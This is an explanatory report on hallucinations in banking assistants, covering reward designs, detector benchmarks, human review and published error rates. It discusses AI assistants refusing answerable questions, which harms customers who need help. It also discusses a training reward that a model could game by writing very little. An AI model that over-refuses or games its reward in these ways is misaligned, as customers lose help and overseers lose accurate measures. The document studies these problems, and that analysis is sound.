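Making a model more sceptical can also lead it to reject true claims. Switching on reasoning in the small model Qwen3-8B raised the share of false claims it correctly rejected from 55% to 67%, but lowered the share of true claims it agreed with from 77% to 70%. A bank's assistant that disputed correct premises would confuse customers who had understood their contracts. For limits and charges, the bank could use ordinary software to check the figures in a question against the current rules, so that the model doesn't have to judge them from memory.

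### Training models to decline or to state fewer wrong facts

Developers can train a model on questions it should decline to answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, explains one way to create these training examples. A language model reviews each training question and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the question depends on a particular source or date. "What is the early repayment charge?" would be such a question, because it can't be answered without knowing the bank and the tariff.

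The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group has tried to reduce false statements by checking answers one fact at a time. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

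A second model splits each answer into facts with four parts: the entity, the metric, the value and the date. One such fact would be that the drinks maker Kweichow Moutai had earnings per share of 70.86 yuan as of 31 March 2025. The second model checks each fact against the retrieved documents. In one of the paper's examples, an answer gives the right amount but dates it 15 May, so the fact is wrong.

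If an answer has $k$ facts, $w$ of them wrong, its reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{2}\left(e^{-\eta\min(w,\gamma)}+r_i\right)$$

$\eta$ controls how quickly the reward falls with each wrong fact, and $\gamma$ caps the number of wrong facts that count. The term $r_i$ is 1 if the answer has at least as many facts as the original model gave for the same question, and 0 otherwise. Yin and colleagues added this term because a model could otherwise avoid errors by writing very little.

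They tested the method on descriptions of stock data and on a broader set that also covered funds and economic statistics. GPT-4o scored each answer 100 if it was fully correct, 60 if it was partly correct and 0 if it had significant errors.

| Model and training | Stock data: score | Facts per answer | Broader data: score | Facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 80.0 | 11.4 | 80.5 | 6.5 |
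| Error penalty only | 83.2 | 10.3 | 81.4 | 7.0 |
| Error penalty and $r_i$ | 83.6 | 11.7 | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 86.5 | 13.4 | 90.2 | 10.8 |
| Error penalty only | 89.0 | 12.0 | 91.9 | 11.2 |
| Error penalty and $r_i$ | 89.5 | 13.5 | 93.3 | 12.3 |

The full method raised the scores modestly, by 1.6 to 3.6 points, without making the answers shorter. The concern about short answers was justified, because with the error penalty alone, answers about stocks had roughly 10% fewer facts than the original model's. This drop did not occur on the broader data.

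The reward does have a different weakness, because it discourages refusals. Suppose $\eta=0.5$ and $\gamma=4$, and the original model gave ten facts. A full-length answer with no errors earns 1, one with two wrong facts earns 0.68, and one with all ten wrong earns 0.57. A refusal and a short answer with only three facts, all correct, both earn 0.5. Other values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ change the numbers but not the order. A full-length answer always earns more than a refusal, unless the original model also gave no facts. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.

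This matters little when the model's task is to describe data it already has, as in these tests. A bank that used the method for customers' questions would need to add questions that lack evidence and reward the model for declining to answer them.

The trained models also still left out information. Missing dates made up 55% of the remaining errors, wrong dates 28% and wrong numbers 17%. Leaving out the date avoids giving a wrong one, but the customer then can't tell whether the figure is current.

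### The cost of refusing too often

A refusal can harm a customer who needs help. Suppose a borrower who can't afford her next payment asks whether she can defer it. If the assistant replies that it has no information, even though the deferral terms are in the passages it was given, she may miss the payment without learning that she could have deferred it. Other customers will wait for the call centre or ask a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't have the bank's documents.

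The threshold rule treats a refusal as costing nothing. If it costs the customer $C$, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{L-C}{G+L}$$

In the mortgage example with a £10 gain and a £90 loss, the threshold was 90%. If a refusal would make the customer miss a deadline and lose £40, the threshold falls to 50%, so the most cautious setting is not always the safest for her.

In the K-FinHallu results, GPT-4o made 186 false refusals and 28 other errors, while Gemini made 3 and 65. If each of the other errors does $W$ times as much harm as a false refusal, the total harm is $186+28W$ for GPT-4o and $3+65W$ for Gemini. These totals are equal when $W$ is about 4.9, so on this set of questions GPT-4o's caution would serve customers better only if a wrong answer did at least five times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is plausible for a question about an early repayment charge but not for one about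 finding a statement in an app. A firm can't rely on an automatic detector to strike this balance, because detectors often misjudge refusals.

An assistant can also avoid some refusals by answering part of a question. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) describes a financial system that checks each claim separately, keeps those that pass and states where the evidence is insufficient. It declines the whole question only if no claim passes. Such a system could tell the mortgage customer that leaving a fixed-rate deal early normally incurs a charge, but that it can't find the percentage for her product.

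When an assistant has to decline, it should explain why. The system in *PassiveQA* (2026) states in its reply whether the subject is absent from its documents or present without the necessary detail. Its standard fallback message suggests consulting "a specialised source", which would not help a borrower with a payment due tomorrow. A bank could instead transfer her to a member of staff and pass on the conversation, so that she doesn't have to explain her situation again.

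## Checking answers before the customer sees them

Better retrieval, doing calculations in code and training the assistant to decline some questions all reduce wrong answers but do not eliminate them. A firm can therefore run each draft answer through a detector before the customer sees it. If the detector flags a draft, the system can correct it, replace it with a refusal or pass the conversation to a member of staff. Detectors also flag some correct answers, and when most answers are correct, these false alarms can outnumber the errors the detector catches.

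### Kinds of detector

Suppose the assistant drafts an answer that gives the mortgage customer's early repayment charge as 4%, although the tariff it retrieved gives 3% for the third year. In *FinReflectKG*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested several kinds of detector that might catch this error.

| Detector | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | The passages, question and answer, with written instructions | A verdict or a score, such as 1 to 5, sometimes with a reason |
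| Fine-tuned classifier | The passages, question and answer | A pass or fail, or a consistency score from 0 to 1 |
| Entailment model | The passages as a premise, and the question and answer as a hypothesis | The probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither |
| Span marker | The passages, question and answer | The words in the answer that seem unsupported, with a confidence score for each group of words |
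| Embedding comparison | A vector for each line of the passages and one for the answer | A similarity score for each line, which software combines into one score, for example by taking the highest |

A judge is a general language model, so a firm can change what it checks by rewriting its instructions. It is often slow and expensive, but *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a basic judge was competitive with more specialised methods. A fine-tuned classifier is trained on labelled examples, so changing its standards usually means retraining it. A span marker can highlight "4%" itself, so a reviewer doesn't have to search the whole answer.

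Embedding comparison is fast but poorly suited to catching wrong numbers, because two sentences that differ only in "3%" and "4%" have nearly identical vectors. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), embedding detectors gave no false alarms when the wrong answers came from unrelated questions, but their false alarm rate was 100% on HaluEval, a general benchmark with more plausible wrong answers.

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the firm chooses the threshold at which it blocks an answer. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also blocks more correct answers.

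### Detector scores on K-FinHallu

Cho and colleagues used 12 language models as judges on the 808 conversations in K-FinHallu, half of which had an error. They summarised each model's precision and recall in an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall, which is possible because of this equal split.

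| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.860 | 11% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.912 | 0.795 | 0.849 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.877 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 0.780 | 0.733 | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.732 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.520 | 0.958 | 0.674 | 88% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B have almost the same F1 but would make very different mistakes in a bank. GPT-4o would wrongly flag a third of the correct answers, while Qwen3-32B would let through nearly 40% of the wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B is barely better than flagging everything. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

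In a harder version of the test, the detectors had to sort replies into faithful answers, hallucinations, false refusals and true refusals. GPT-5 classified 85.5% of replies correctly overall but only 62.5% of refusals. It identified 90% of the false refusals but only 35% of the true ones, apparently because it classed refusal itself as an error. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, identifying 94% of the true refusals and none of the false ones.

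A detector that tends to flag refusals could make an assistant less safe. For example, an assistant may correctly reply that it can't find the charge for the customer's product. If the detector flags this reply and the system prompts the model to try again, the model may give a figure from the wrong tariff.

Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on up to 2,624 conversations, which took about four hours on eight graphics processors. Its accuracy on the four-way task rose from 68.8% to 89.6%, higher than GPT-5's. The training examples included a short rationale that established whether the passages contained the answer, then assessed the reply. Without the rationale, accuracy reached only 82.2%. The best version still scored lowest on refusals, at 75.0%.

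This is a cheap way to build a detector, but the comparison favours the fine-tuned model. Although the training and test documents came from different institutions, the same procedure created the errors in both, and GPT-5 had not been trained on errors made that way.

### What happens when most answers are right

Half of the answers in K-FinHallu were wrong, but a bank would probably not keep using an assistant with that error rate. Suppose instead that 5% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and that the detector performs as Gemini-2.5-Flash did, catching 83.9% of wrong answers and flagging 11.1% of correct ones.

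| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 420 | 1,055 | 1,475 |
| Let through | 80 | 8,445 | 8,525 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 28% of the flagged answers are wrong, although the detector's precision in the benchmark was 88%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is wrong, the detector's recall is $r$ and it flags a share $f$ of right answers, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

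With the same detector, 65% of warnings would be correct if 20% of answers were wrong, but only 7% if 1% of answers were wrong. The warnings therefore become less reliable as the assistant improves. Gemini-2.5-Pro gives fewer false alarms, but at a 5% error rate only 35% of its warnings would be correct, and it would miss about 100 errors instead of 80.

The detector helps customers whose answers it lets through, since under 1% of those answers are wrong, compared with 5% before. But it also blocks correct answers for 1,055 customers. If the system replaces every flagged answer with a refusal, it makes about 2.5 needless refusals for each error it stops. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal, so a firm might again set different thresholds for different subjects.

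### Long filings and misleading test scores

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tested hallucination detectors on the long documents that companies file with US regulators. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how the test was built. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each question about a passage of roughly 500 tokens, and human experts checked some of the answers. Ji and colleagues then surrounded the passages with other text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens in total, and placed the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Detectors did worse as the text grew longer, but fine-tuning a small model on similar data made it substantially better at detecting hallucinations.

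A company blog post (Thrift, 2026) gives some of the scores from *PHANTOM* (NeurIPS 2025). Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1 on the short passages, at 0.916, but it had written the answers it was judging. A Qwen3 reasoning model scored 0.882, and a model with 7 billion parameters did little better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues found that a detector could do well on PHANTOM by using the length of the answers, without reading the filings. In 15,443 pairs of answers, the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would catch every hallucination and flag at most half of the faithful answers, for an F1 of at least 0.80. Nothing in particular would lead an untrained judge to use this rule, but a model fine-tuned on PHANTOM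 could easily learn it. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore disappear when the detector checks a bank's own answers.

PHANTOM also has little variety. Its creators classified 81.3% of its errors as misrepresentations of the source, 17.9% as unverifiable and only 0.8% as contradictions. Chen and colleagues had a language model generate nine kinds of error and used a separate check to confirm that each attempt had worked. A detector based on a language model then missed these shares of the confirmed errors:

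| Kind of error | Missed |
|---|---|
| PHANTOM's usual kind | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| Drift from the instructions | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Hallucinated reasoning | 23.6% |
| Wrong company, person or other entity | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| False regulatory claim | 5.3% |

The detector was better at catching small changes than answers that departed a long way from the correct one. This seems odd, but a changed number directly contradicts a number in the source. A longer rewrite may contain a plausible inference that the source neither states nor rules out. For a bank, this means that a detector that reliably catches "4%" in place of "3%" might still accept a paragraph of unsupported reasoning about whether the customer should leave her deal. (Another table in the paper gives somewhat different results for the same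 detector, so small differences between the categories mean little.)

Unlike Ji and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found no link between source length and the miss rate, which stayed between 19% and 24%. On another benchmark, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower for texts over 5,000 characters than for short ones. Because length sometimes affects detection, it seems sensible to give a detector the passages an answer is based on rather than whole documents.

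Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these detectors because 3,654 of the 4,086 examples were hallucinations. Flagging every answer would have been 89% accurate, while the original detector was 80.2% accurate. Chen and colleagues raised this to 95.6% by having the detector decide whether an answer was hallucinated before naming the kind of error, but they also gave it the correct answer for comparison. A bank's detector won't have the correct answer, because if the bank had that answer, it could send it to the customer.

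The length problem in PHANTOM is one reason to audit detectors. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Zollicoffer and colleagues that altered chains of reasoning, either by inserting the correct final answer or by removing the steps that announced an answer. Several detectors relied on those cues rather than on the reasoning. In a medical study, detectors with competitive F1 scores did not always locate the error. A bank could run a similar audit by replacing the retrieved passages with unrelated ones. If the detector still approves the same answers, it isn't using the evidence.

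### Detectors that receive wrong facts

Kumar and colleagues tested detectors on errors that a model had made on its own, not planted ones. A large Qwen model wrote questions and answers about pages from the annual reports of large US companies, using the text and short records that software had extracted from the page, such as one linking Procter & Gamble to guidance of 4% for fiscal 2024. Reviewers judged that 242 of the 755 answers lacked proper support. The researchers had chosen pages with at least one suspect answer, so this is not a typical error rate.

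Each detector evaluated the answers twice, once with only the page and once with both the page and the extracted records. Nobody had checked the records, and some were wrong.

| Detector | F1, page only | F1, with records | MCC, page only | MCC, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 |
| Vectara's classifier | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
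| LettuceDetect, a span marker | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 |
| Qwen embeddings | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Entailment model | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 |

The respectable F1 scores in this test appear to measure how well a detector recognises supported answers, which made up 68% of the total. Even a program that approved every answer would score 0.81. The entailment model approved 98% of the answers and, with only the page, correctly rejected just 13 of the 242 unsupported ones.

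The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of supported answers the detector approves, and $TN$ is the number of unsupported answers it rejects. $FP$ is the number of unsupported answers it approves, and $FN$ is the number of supported answers it rejects. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that approves everything has $TN=FN=0$, which makes the top of the fraction zero, and by convention it scores 0.

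By this measure, the extracted records made checking much worse. The Qwen judge's score fell by 59%, and the span marker's fell by 84%. The records changed the Qwen judge's verdict on 113 answers, correcting 20 and making 93 wrong. The most common fault was a record with the wrong period, and the judges tended to follow a neatly structured record even when the page contradicted it. Embedding comparison's score fell by only 9%, but it had started lower.

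If a row in a ledger of typed facts like VeNRA's is wrong, a detector that reads the row may approve the answer calculated from it. The detector should therefore check the answer against the original text.

The exact scores are uncertain for two reasons. Kumar and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on the same answers they used to score it, which inflates the scores. They also labelled an answer a hallucination if the record behind it was wrong, even if the page supported the answer. A detector given only the page could not catch these errors, so its score may be too low.

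### Automatic correction

Some systems try to repair a flagged answer. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) took correct answers from FinQA and TAT-QA, inserted errors and trained small models to find and fix them. In one example, the original answer gives the annual interest on a company's bonds due in September 2018 as $19.5 million. The altered version changes the date to August 2008 and adds a sentence about what the company did with the money. The trained model should restore the date and mark the extra sentence as unverifiable, since the source has nothing to replace it with.

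Their best model, a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4, had an F1 of 97.5 out of 100 for detecting these errors, compared with 90.3 for OpenAI's o3. Which of the two corrected them better depended on the model doing the scoring. GPT-4 Turbo scored the factual accuracy of the altered answers at 40.1 before correction, 91.4 after Phi-4 edited them and 91.0 after o3 did. When o3-mini did the scoring, o3 led by 94.5 to 84.6, and a Llama model also rated o3's corrections higher. GPT-4.1 mini's corrections barely improved the answers.

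An editor can also introduce errors, and an overall factuality score doesn't separate these from the errors the editor failed to fix. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, suppose an editor corrected 400 of the 500 wrong ones. If it also made more than about 4% of the 9,500 right answers wrong, it would create more errors than it removed. For charges and limits, a bank can avoid much of this risk by rerunning the fixed calculation instead of letting a model rewrite the figure.

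### VeNRA's Sentinel

Agand built a small detector for VeNRA, called the Sentinel, that outputs its classification in a single token to keep the delay short. It reads the question, the source text, the answer and the program that calculated it, then classifies the answer as supported, unfounded or general financial knowledge that needs no source. The median time was 0.14 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds when a model first wrote up to 150 tokens of reasoning.

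Agand trained the Sentinel to give its verdict first, followed by an explanation of about 150 tokens. At first, the model learned to write fluent explanations but approved nearly everything. Ordinary training gives every token equal weight, so the verdict contributed less than 0.7% of the training signal. Agand fixed this by giving the two main verdicts 50 times as much weight as the other tokens.

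A program created the training errors by altering correct records to imitate common mistakes in financial systems. It took a number from a neighbouring cell, changed the year in the question, replaced the source document, or swapped "millions" and "billions". It could also put a wrong input into the calculation and run the program again, so that the answer matched the arithmetic but not the source.

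On the test set, the Sentinel judged both the original and the damaged record correctly in 93.0% of pairs. It caught 83.6% of natural errors, compared with 2.1% for the same model before training, but it flagged 18.5% of correct answers. If 5% of a bank's answers were wrong, only about 19% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

Agand reports that the Sentinel outperformed much larger models, but the test used 46 pairs with the kinds of damage it had trained on. Three of the six larger models also had to answer in one token, without any reasoning. More usefully, VeNRA labels an answer uncertain and sends it to a person or a larger model if the probabilities of the Sentinel's two most likely verdicts differ by less than 0.15.

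### Do injected errors resemble real ones?

Researchers usually plant errors because real ones are hard to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural hallucinations are fairly rare, unpredictable and costly to label, and vary between models. With planted errors, researchers already know where each one is. But *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, warns that good results on artificial errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

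Agand argues that errors written by language models are often too obvious. A real assistant is more likely to copy last year's figure than to invent a takeover. Results on HaluEval, whose errors came from a language model, fit this argument. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, every detector scored above 0.8 on HaluEval and one reached 0.996, while other scores in the same comparison stayed below 0.7.

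The share of errors a checking model catches also depends on which model wrote them. In K-FinHallu, GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant answers planted by GPT-4o but only 41% of those planted by Gemini. GPT-4o tended to change the subject noticeably, whereas Gemini used a nearby fact from the same document. Across all types of error, Gemini-2.5-Flash caught on average 89% of GPT-4o's errors and 76% of its own.

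The mix of errors also affects recall, though modestly. Contradictions made up 39% of the errors in K-FinHallu but only 20% in the live Korean service, where unverifiable statements and false acceptances were more common. Applying Gemini-2.5-Flash's recall for each type to the live mix lowers its overall recall from 84% to about 80%. This assumes that real errors of each type are as easy to catch as planted ones, which nobody has established for that service.

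Evidence also suggests that training on planted errors helps detectors catch real ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of scientific peer reviews, a detector trained only on artificial errors caught all 20 real hallucinations that annotators had found in 1,161 reviews. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, about 250, so only about 7% of its warnings were right. With just 20 cases, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 86%. The Sentinel's improvement on natural errors also suggests that this kind of training helps.

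Planted errors therefore seem useful for training and comparing detectors, but not for predicting how many errors a detector will miss in use. To estimate that, a bank needs to label a random sample of its own assistant's answers, including ones the detector approved, because any errors it missed will be among those.

### Human review

A reviewer who receives only a fluent answer and a warning is little better placed than the customer to spot the mistake. For the mortgage question, the reviewer needs to see:

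- the whole conversation, in case the assistant misunderstood which loan she meant;
- the line of the tariff behind the answer, with its heading, its dates and the borrowers it covers;
- the calculation and its inputs, such as 3% of £180,000;
- the words that the detector flagged, and its reason if it gave one.

The screens that researchers built for their own annotators had some of these features. Cho and colleagues displayed the conversation, the retrieved passages and the reply together. Kumar and colleagues showed the source page, the extracted records, the supporting lines and the model's reasoning, but hid the automatic verdicts so that these would not influence the annotators. A bank would lose time if it hid the detector's warning from every reviewer, but it could hide the warning in a sample of cases and compare those decisions with the ones reviewers made when they saw it.

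The benchmarks offer only indirect evidence on whether reviewers catch fluent errors. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that re-annotated existing benchmarks and found hallucinations the original labels had missed. Agand also found mistakes in records people had prepared as correct examples. In K-FinHallu, annotators agreed 96% of the time on whether an ordinary reply was correct, but only 85% of the time on whether a planted error was of the intended type. For the second task, they knew the reply contained a planted error, whereas a reviewer at a bank would not know in advance that a reply was wrong.

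Bank staff would also work under more pressure than these annotators. In the base-rate example, they would have to review 1,475 flagged answers, which would take about 74 hours at three minutes each. Because 72% of those answers would be correct, reviewers might get used to approving them. If they caught 80% of the errors among the flagged answers, they would miss 84. Together with the 80 errors the detector missed, 164 wrong answers would reach customers, about a third of the original 500.

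Some errors, such as the misused terms that larger detectors still miss, also need a reviewer who knows the product. Assigning someone to approve answers doesn't ensure that they will notice the wrong ones.

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to the review queue and blocking those answers from reaching customers. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between about 71% and 87%. Some planted errors should be plausible, such as a charge that belongs to a different mortgage, because a test with only obvious mistakes would overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

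## How often deployed assistants and public chatbots get money questions wrong

Few financial firms publish error rates for their assistants, so most available figures come from tests of general-purpose chatbots. The rates range from about a fifth of answers in one live service to more than half in a test of public chatbots, partly because the tests count different things as errors.

### A live service in Korea

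Cho and colleagues got their figures on real errors from a company that uses RAG to answer financial questions. Human assessors read 2,265 of the service's answers and flagged 960 of them, or 42%, as errors. This was a broad category. It included hallucinations, but also answers that needed trimming, relied on outdated documents or dealt badly with attempts to manipulate the assistant. Financial experts then inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 hallucinations. Applying that share to all the flagged answers gives the estimated rate:

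$$\frac{960}{2265}\times\frac{224}{434}\approx 21.9\%$$

The estimate assumes that the 434 inspected answers were typical of all 960 flagged answers. Cho and colleagues don't explain how the 434 were chosen. If the choice was random, sampling error would put the rate between about 20% and 23%. If the experts began with the most suspicious answers, the true rate could be much lower. It would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 flagged answers contained hallucinations, and 33.1% if all of them did.

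The calculation also assumes that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the 1,305 answers they didn't flag. If 5% of those answers contained one, the overall rate would be about 25%.

The last column below spreads the 21.9% across the types of error in the same proportions as the 224 confirmed cases.

| Error | Confirmed cases | Estimated share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated detail | 73 | 7.1% |
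| False acceptance | 65 | 6.3% |
| Number error | 22 | 2.1% |
| Term misunderstanding | 11 | 1.1% |
| Inconsistency with earlier turns | 11 | 1.1% |
| False refusal | 11 | 1.1% |
| Condition not satisfied | 10 | 1.0% |
| Subjective opinion | 9 | 0.9% |
| Off-topic drift | 8 | 0.8% |
| Question misunderstanding | 3 | 0.3% |
| Changed modifier | 1 | 0.1% |

Fabricated details, such as invented conditions, and false acceptances, where the assistant answered without evidence, made up 62% of the hallucinations. Number errors made up only 10%. A number error here means a figure that contradicts the retrieved passages, so the 22 number errors don't include every wrong figure. A fee that the assistant made up would probably count as a fabricated detail. A program that only compares the figures in an answer with those in the source would still miss most of the errors in the table.

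Some of these hallucinations may have been true by luck, but the 21.9% may also leave out false answers that were faithful to an outdated document.

An estimated 14% of the live service's replies were contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o and 5.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash when Cho and colleagues supplied the passages. The live service had to find its own passages and answer messier questions, which probably explains some of the difference. It may also have used a weaker model.

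Cho and colleagues describe the exercise as both an internal field test and a pilot study, and they don't report its date, the model used or the mix of questions. Testers trying to break an assistant ask harder questions than most customers do. The figure is useful evidence that a real service can have a high error rate, but it would be a poor estimate of the rate for a British bank's assistant in December 2026.

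### Two tests by Which?

In September 2025 Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools and published the results that November. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility included whether a reply warned people to seek professional advice. Overall scores ranged from 55% to 71%, but they combine all four subjects, so they don't show how well any tool answered questions about money.

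Which? ran a narrower test in 2026. It used search trends to choose 15 common questions about personal finance, then put them to the free versions of five tools. Its researchers scored each reply out of 20 on each of five qualities, partly following a Stanford University framework for evaluating language models.

| Tool | 2025 score, four subjects | 2026 score, money only | 2026 accuracy | 2026 clarity |
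|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% | 70% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% | 68% |
| Meta AI | 55% | – | – | – |

Neither set of scores is an error rate. An accuracy score of 58% doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong, because a mostly correct reply could earn 14 points out of 20. The overall scores also reward good presentation. Every tool scored higher for clarity than for accuracy in 2026, and the gap was ten points for Perplexity.

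Marking answers for quality can catch harmful ones that a count of false statements would miss. In the 2025 test, researchers asked how to check a tax code and claim a refund. ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free government service, but also to companies that charge high fees for this. Such replies could cost a customer money even if every sentence in them were accurate.

Perplexity came first in 2025 and joint last in 2026, but this doesn't show that it got worse, because both the questions and the marking had changed. Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, which is a reasonable objection. If a tool's score typically varied by 20 points from one question to the next, its average over 15 questions would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Google's Overviews answered only 28 of the 40 questions in the earlier test, since they don't appear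 for every search, and Which? adjusted their score to allow for this.

The tools did best on questions with stable answers that are easy to find online, such as how equity release works (a way for older homeowners to take money out of the value of their homes). They did worse on questions whose answers change often. Asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented a product, Copilot gave inaccurate rates, and the other three failed to identify the best ones. Copilot and Google's Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

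Several tools also answered as if the customer were American. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. This is the same kind of error as retrieving the wrong tariff, except that the correct answer depends on the customer's country, which the customer never stated.

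The tools usually requested more information when a question obviously needed it. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity requested both salary and deposit before estimating how much someone could borrow for a mortgage, while the two Google tools requested only salary.

### Saturn's pass-or-fail test

The highest error rate comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Its *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. On average, the models made mistakes 57% of the time. According to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Saturn asked each question five times and left one retired model out of this average. The average therefore covers 10,285 answers from 17 models.

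An answer counted as a mistake if it omitted any figure, rule, warning or deadline that Saturn required for that question. The table combines Randall's figures with those in Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*.

| Models | Failed, all questions | Failed, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 57% | 88% |
| Free models | 63% | 93% |
| Paid models | 49% | – |
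| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 39% | 67% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Luna | 58% | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 99% |

The hard questions had several parts and combined tax rules with precise figures. Even on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, 46% of answers failed.

Omissions were the most common problem. Randall reports that 18.4% of failures lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. If Saturn assigned each failed answer to a single type, about 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete and about 25% failed for other reasons, though the 25% may include answers with missing warnings. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or roughly one in 29 of all answers. In one such answer, Claude claimed that a graduate who moved abroad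 could stop repaying a student loan.

The remaining 25% is close to the Korean service's hallucination rate, but probably by coincidence. The Korean assistant answered from supplied documents, and Saturn included questions it expected to be difficult.

An all-or-nothing standard produces high failure rates even when most of each answer is right. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of including each required point, independently of the others. Its chance of passing depends on the number of points:

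$$0.9^{6}\approx 53\%,\qquad 0.9^{8}\approx 43\%,\qquad 0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$$

These are almost exactly Saturn's pass rates for easy questions, all questions and hard questions. The numbers of points are invented, but they show that longer checklists alone could explain the drop on hard questions, even if the models were no worse at any single step.

Strict marking can still be appropriate, because a missing point may change which decision is right. Some models advised people in debt to pay off the debts with the highest interest first. That is sensible for someone choosing between two credit cards, but Actuarial Post explains that a person behind on rent or council tax needs to pay those first or risk eviction or a visit from bailiffs.

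The 57% also depends on which models Saturn included. The figure gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use each one, and the averages are consistent with a mix of ten free models and seven paid ones. With paid models alone, it would have been 49%. Repeating each question five times helps measure a model's consistency, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. With 121 questions, each model's rate has a margin of error of about nine points. The rates for ChatGPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 are therefore too close to tell apart, while the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

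Saturn benefits if people conclude that public chatbots are unreliable. According to Randall, its customers are more than 750 advice firms with 6,500 advisers. In July, Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) described a new product for such firms, due in September, the month the test results came out. Saturn also set the pass criteria. None of this makes the examples false, and anyone can see how strictly Saturn treated omissions, but an independent group should repeat the test before anyone treats 57% as a general error rate.

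### Do chatbots agree with one another?

*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study, published in June 2026, that tested whether different chatbots give the same person the same advice. The researchers wrote three scenarios and gave them to seven tools: a 30-year-old with a family and an income of $100,000 asking how much to keep for emergencies, a retired couple asking how much to withdraw from their savings, and a cautious investor asking how to invest $300,000. The researchers then changed only the race or gender of the person in the scenario.

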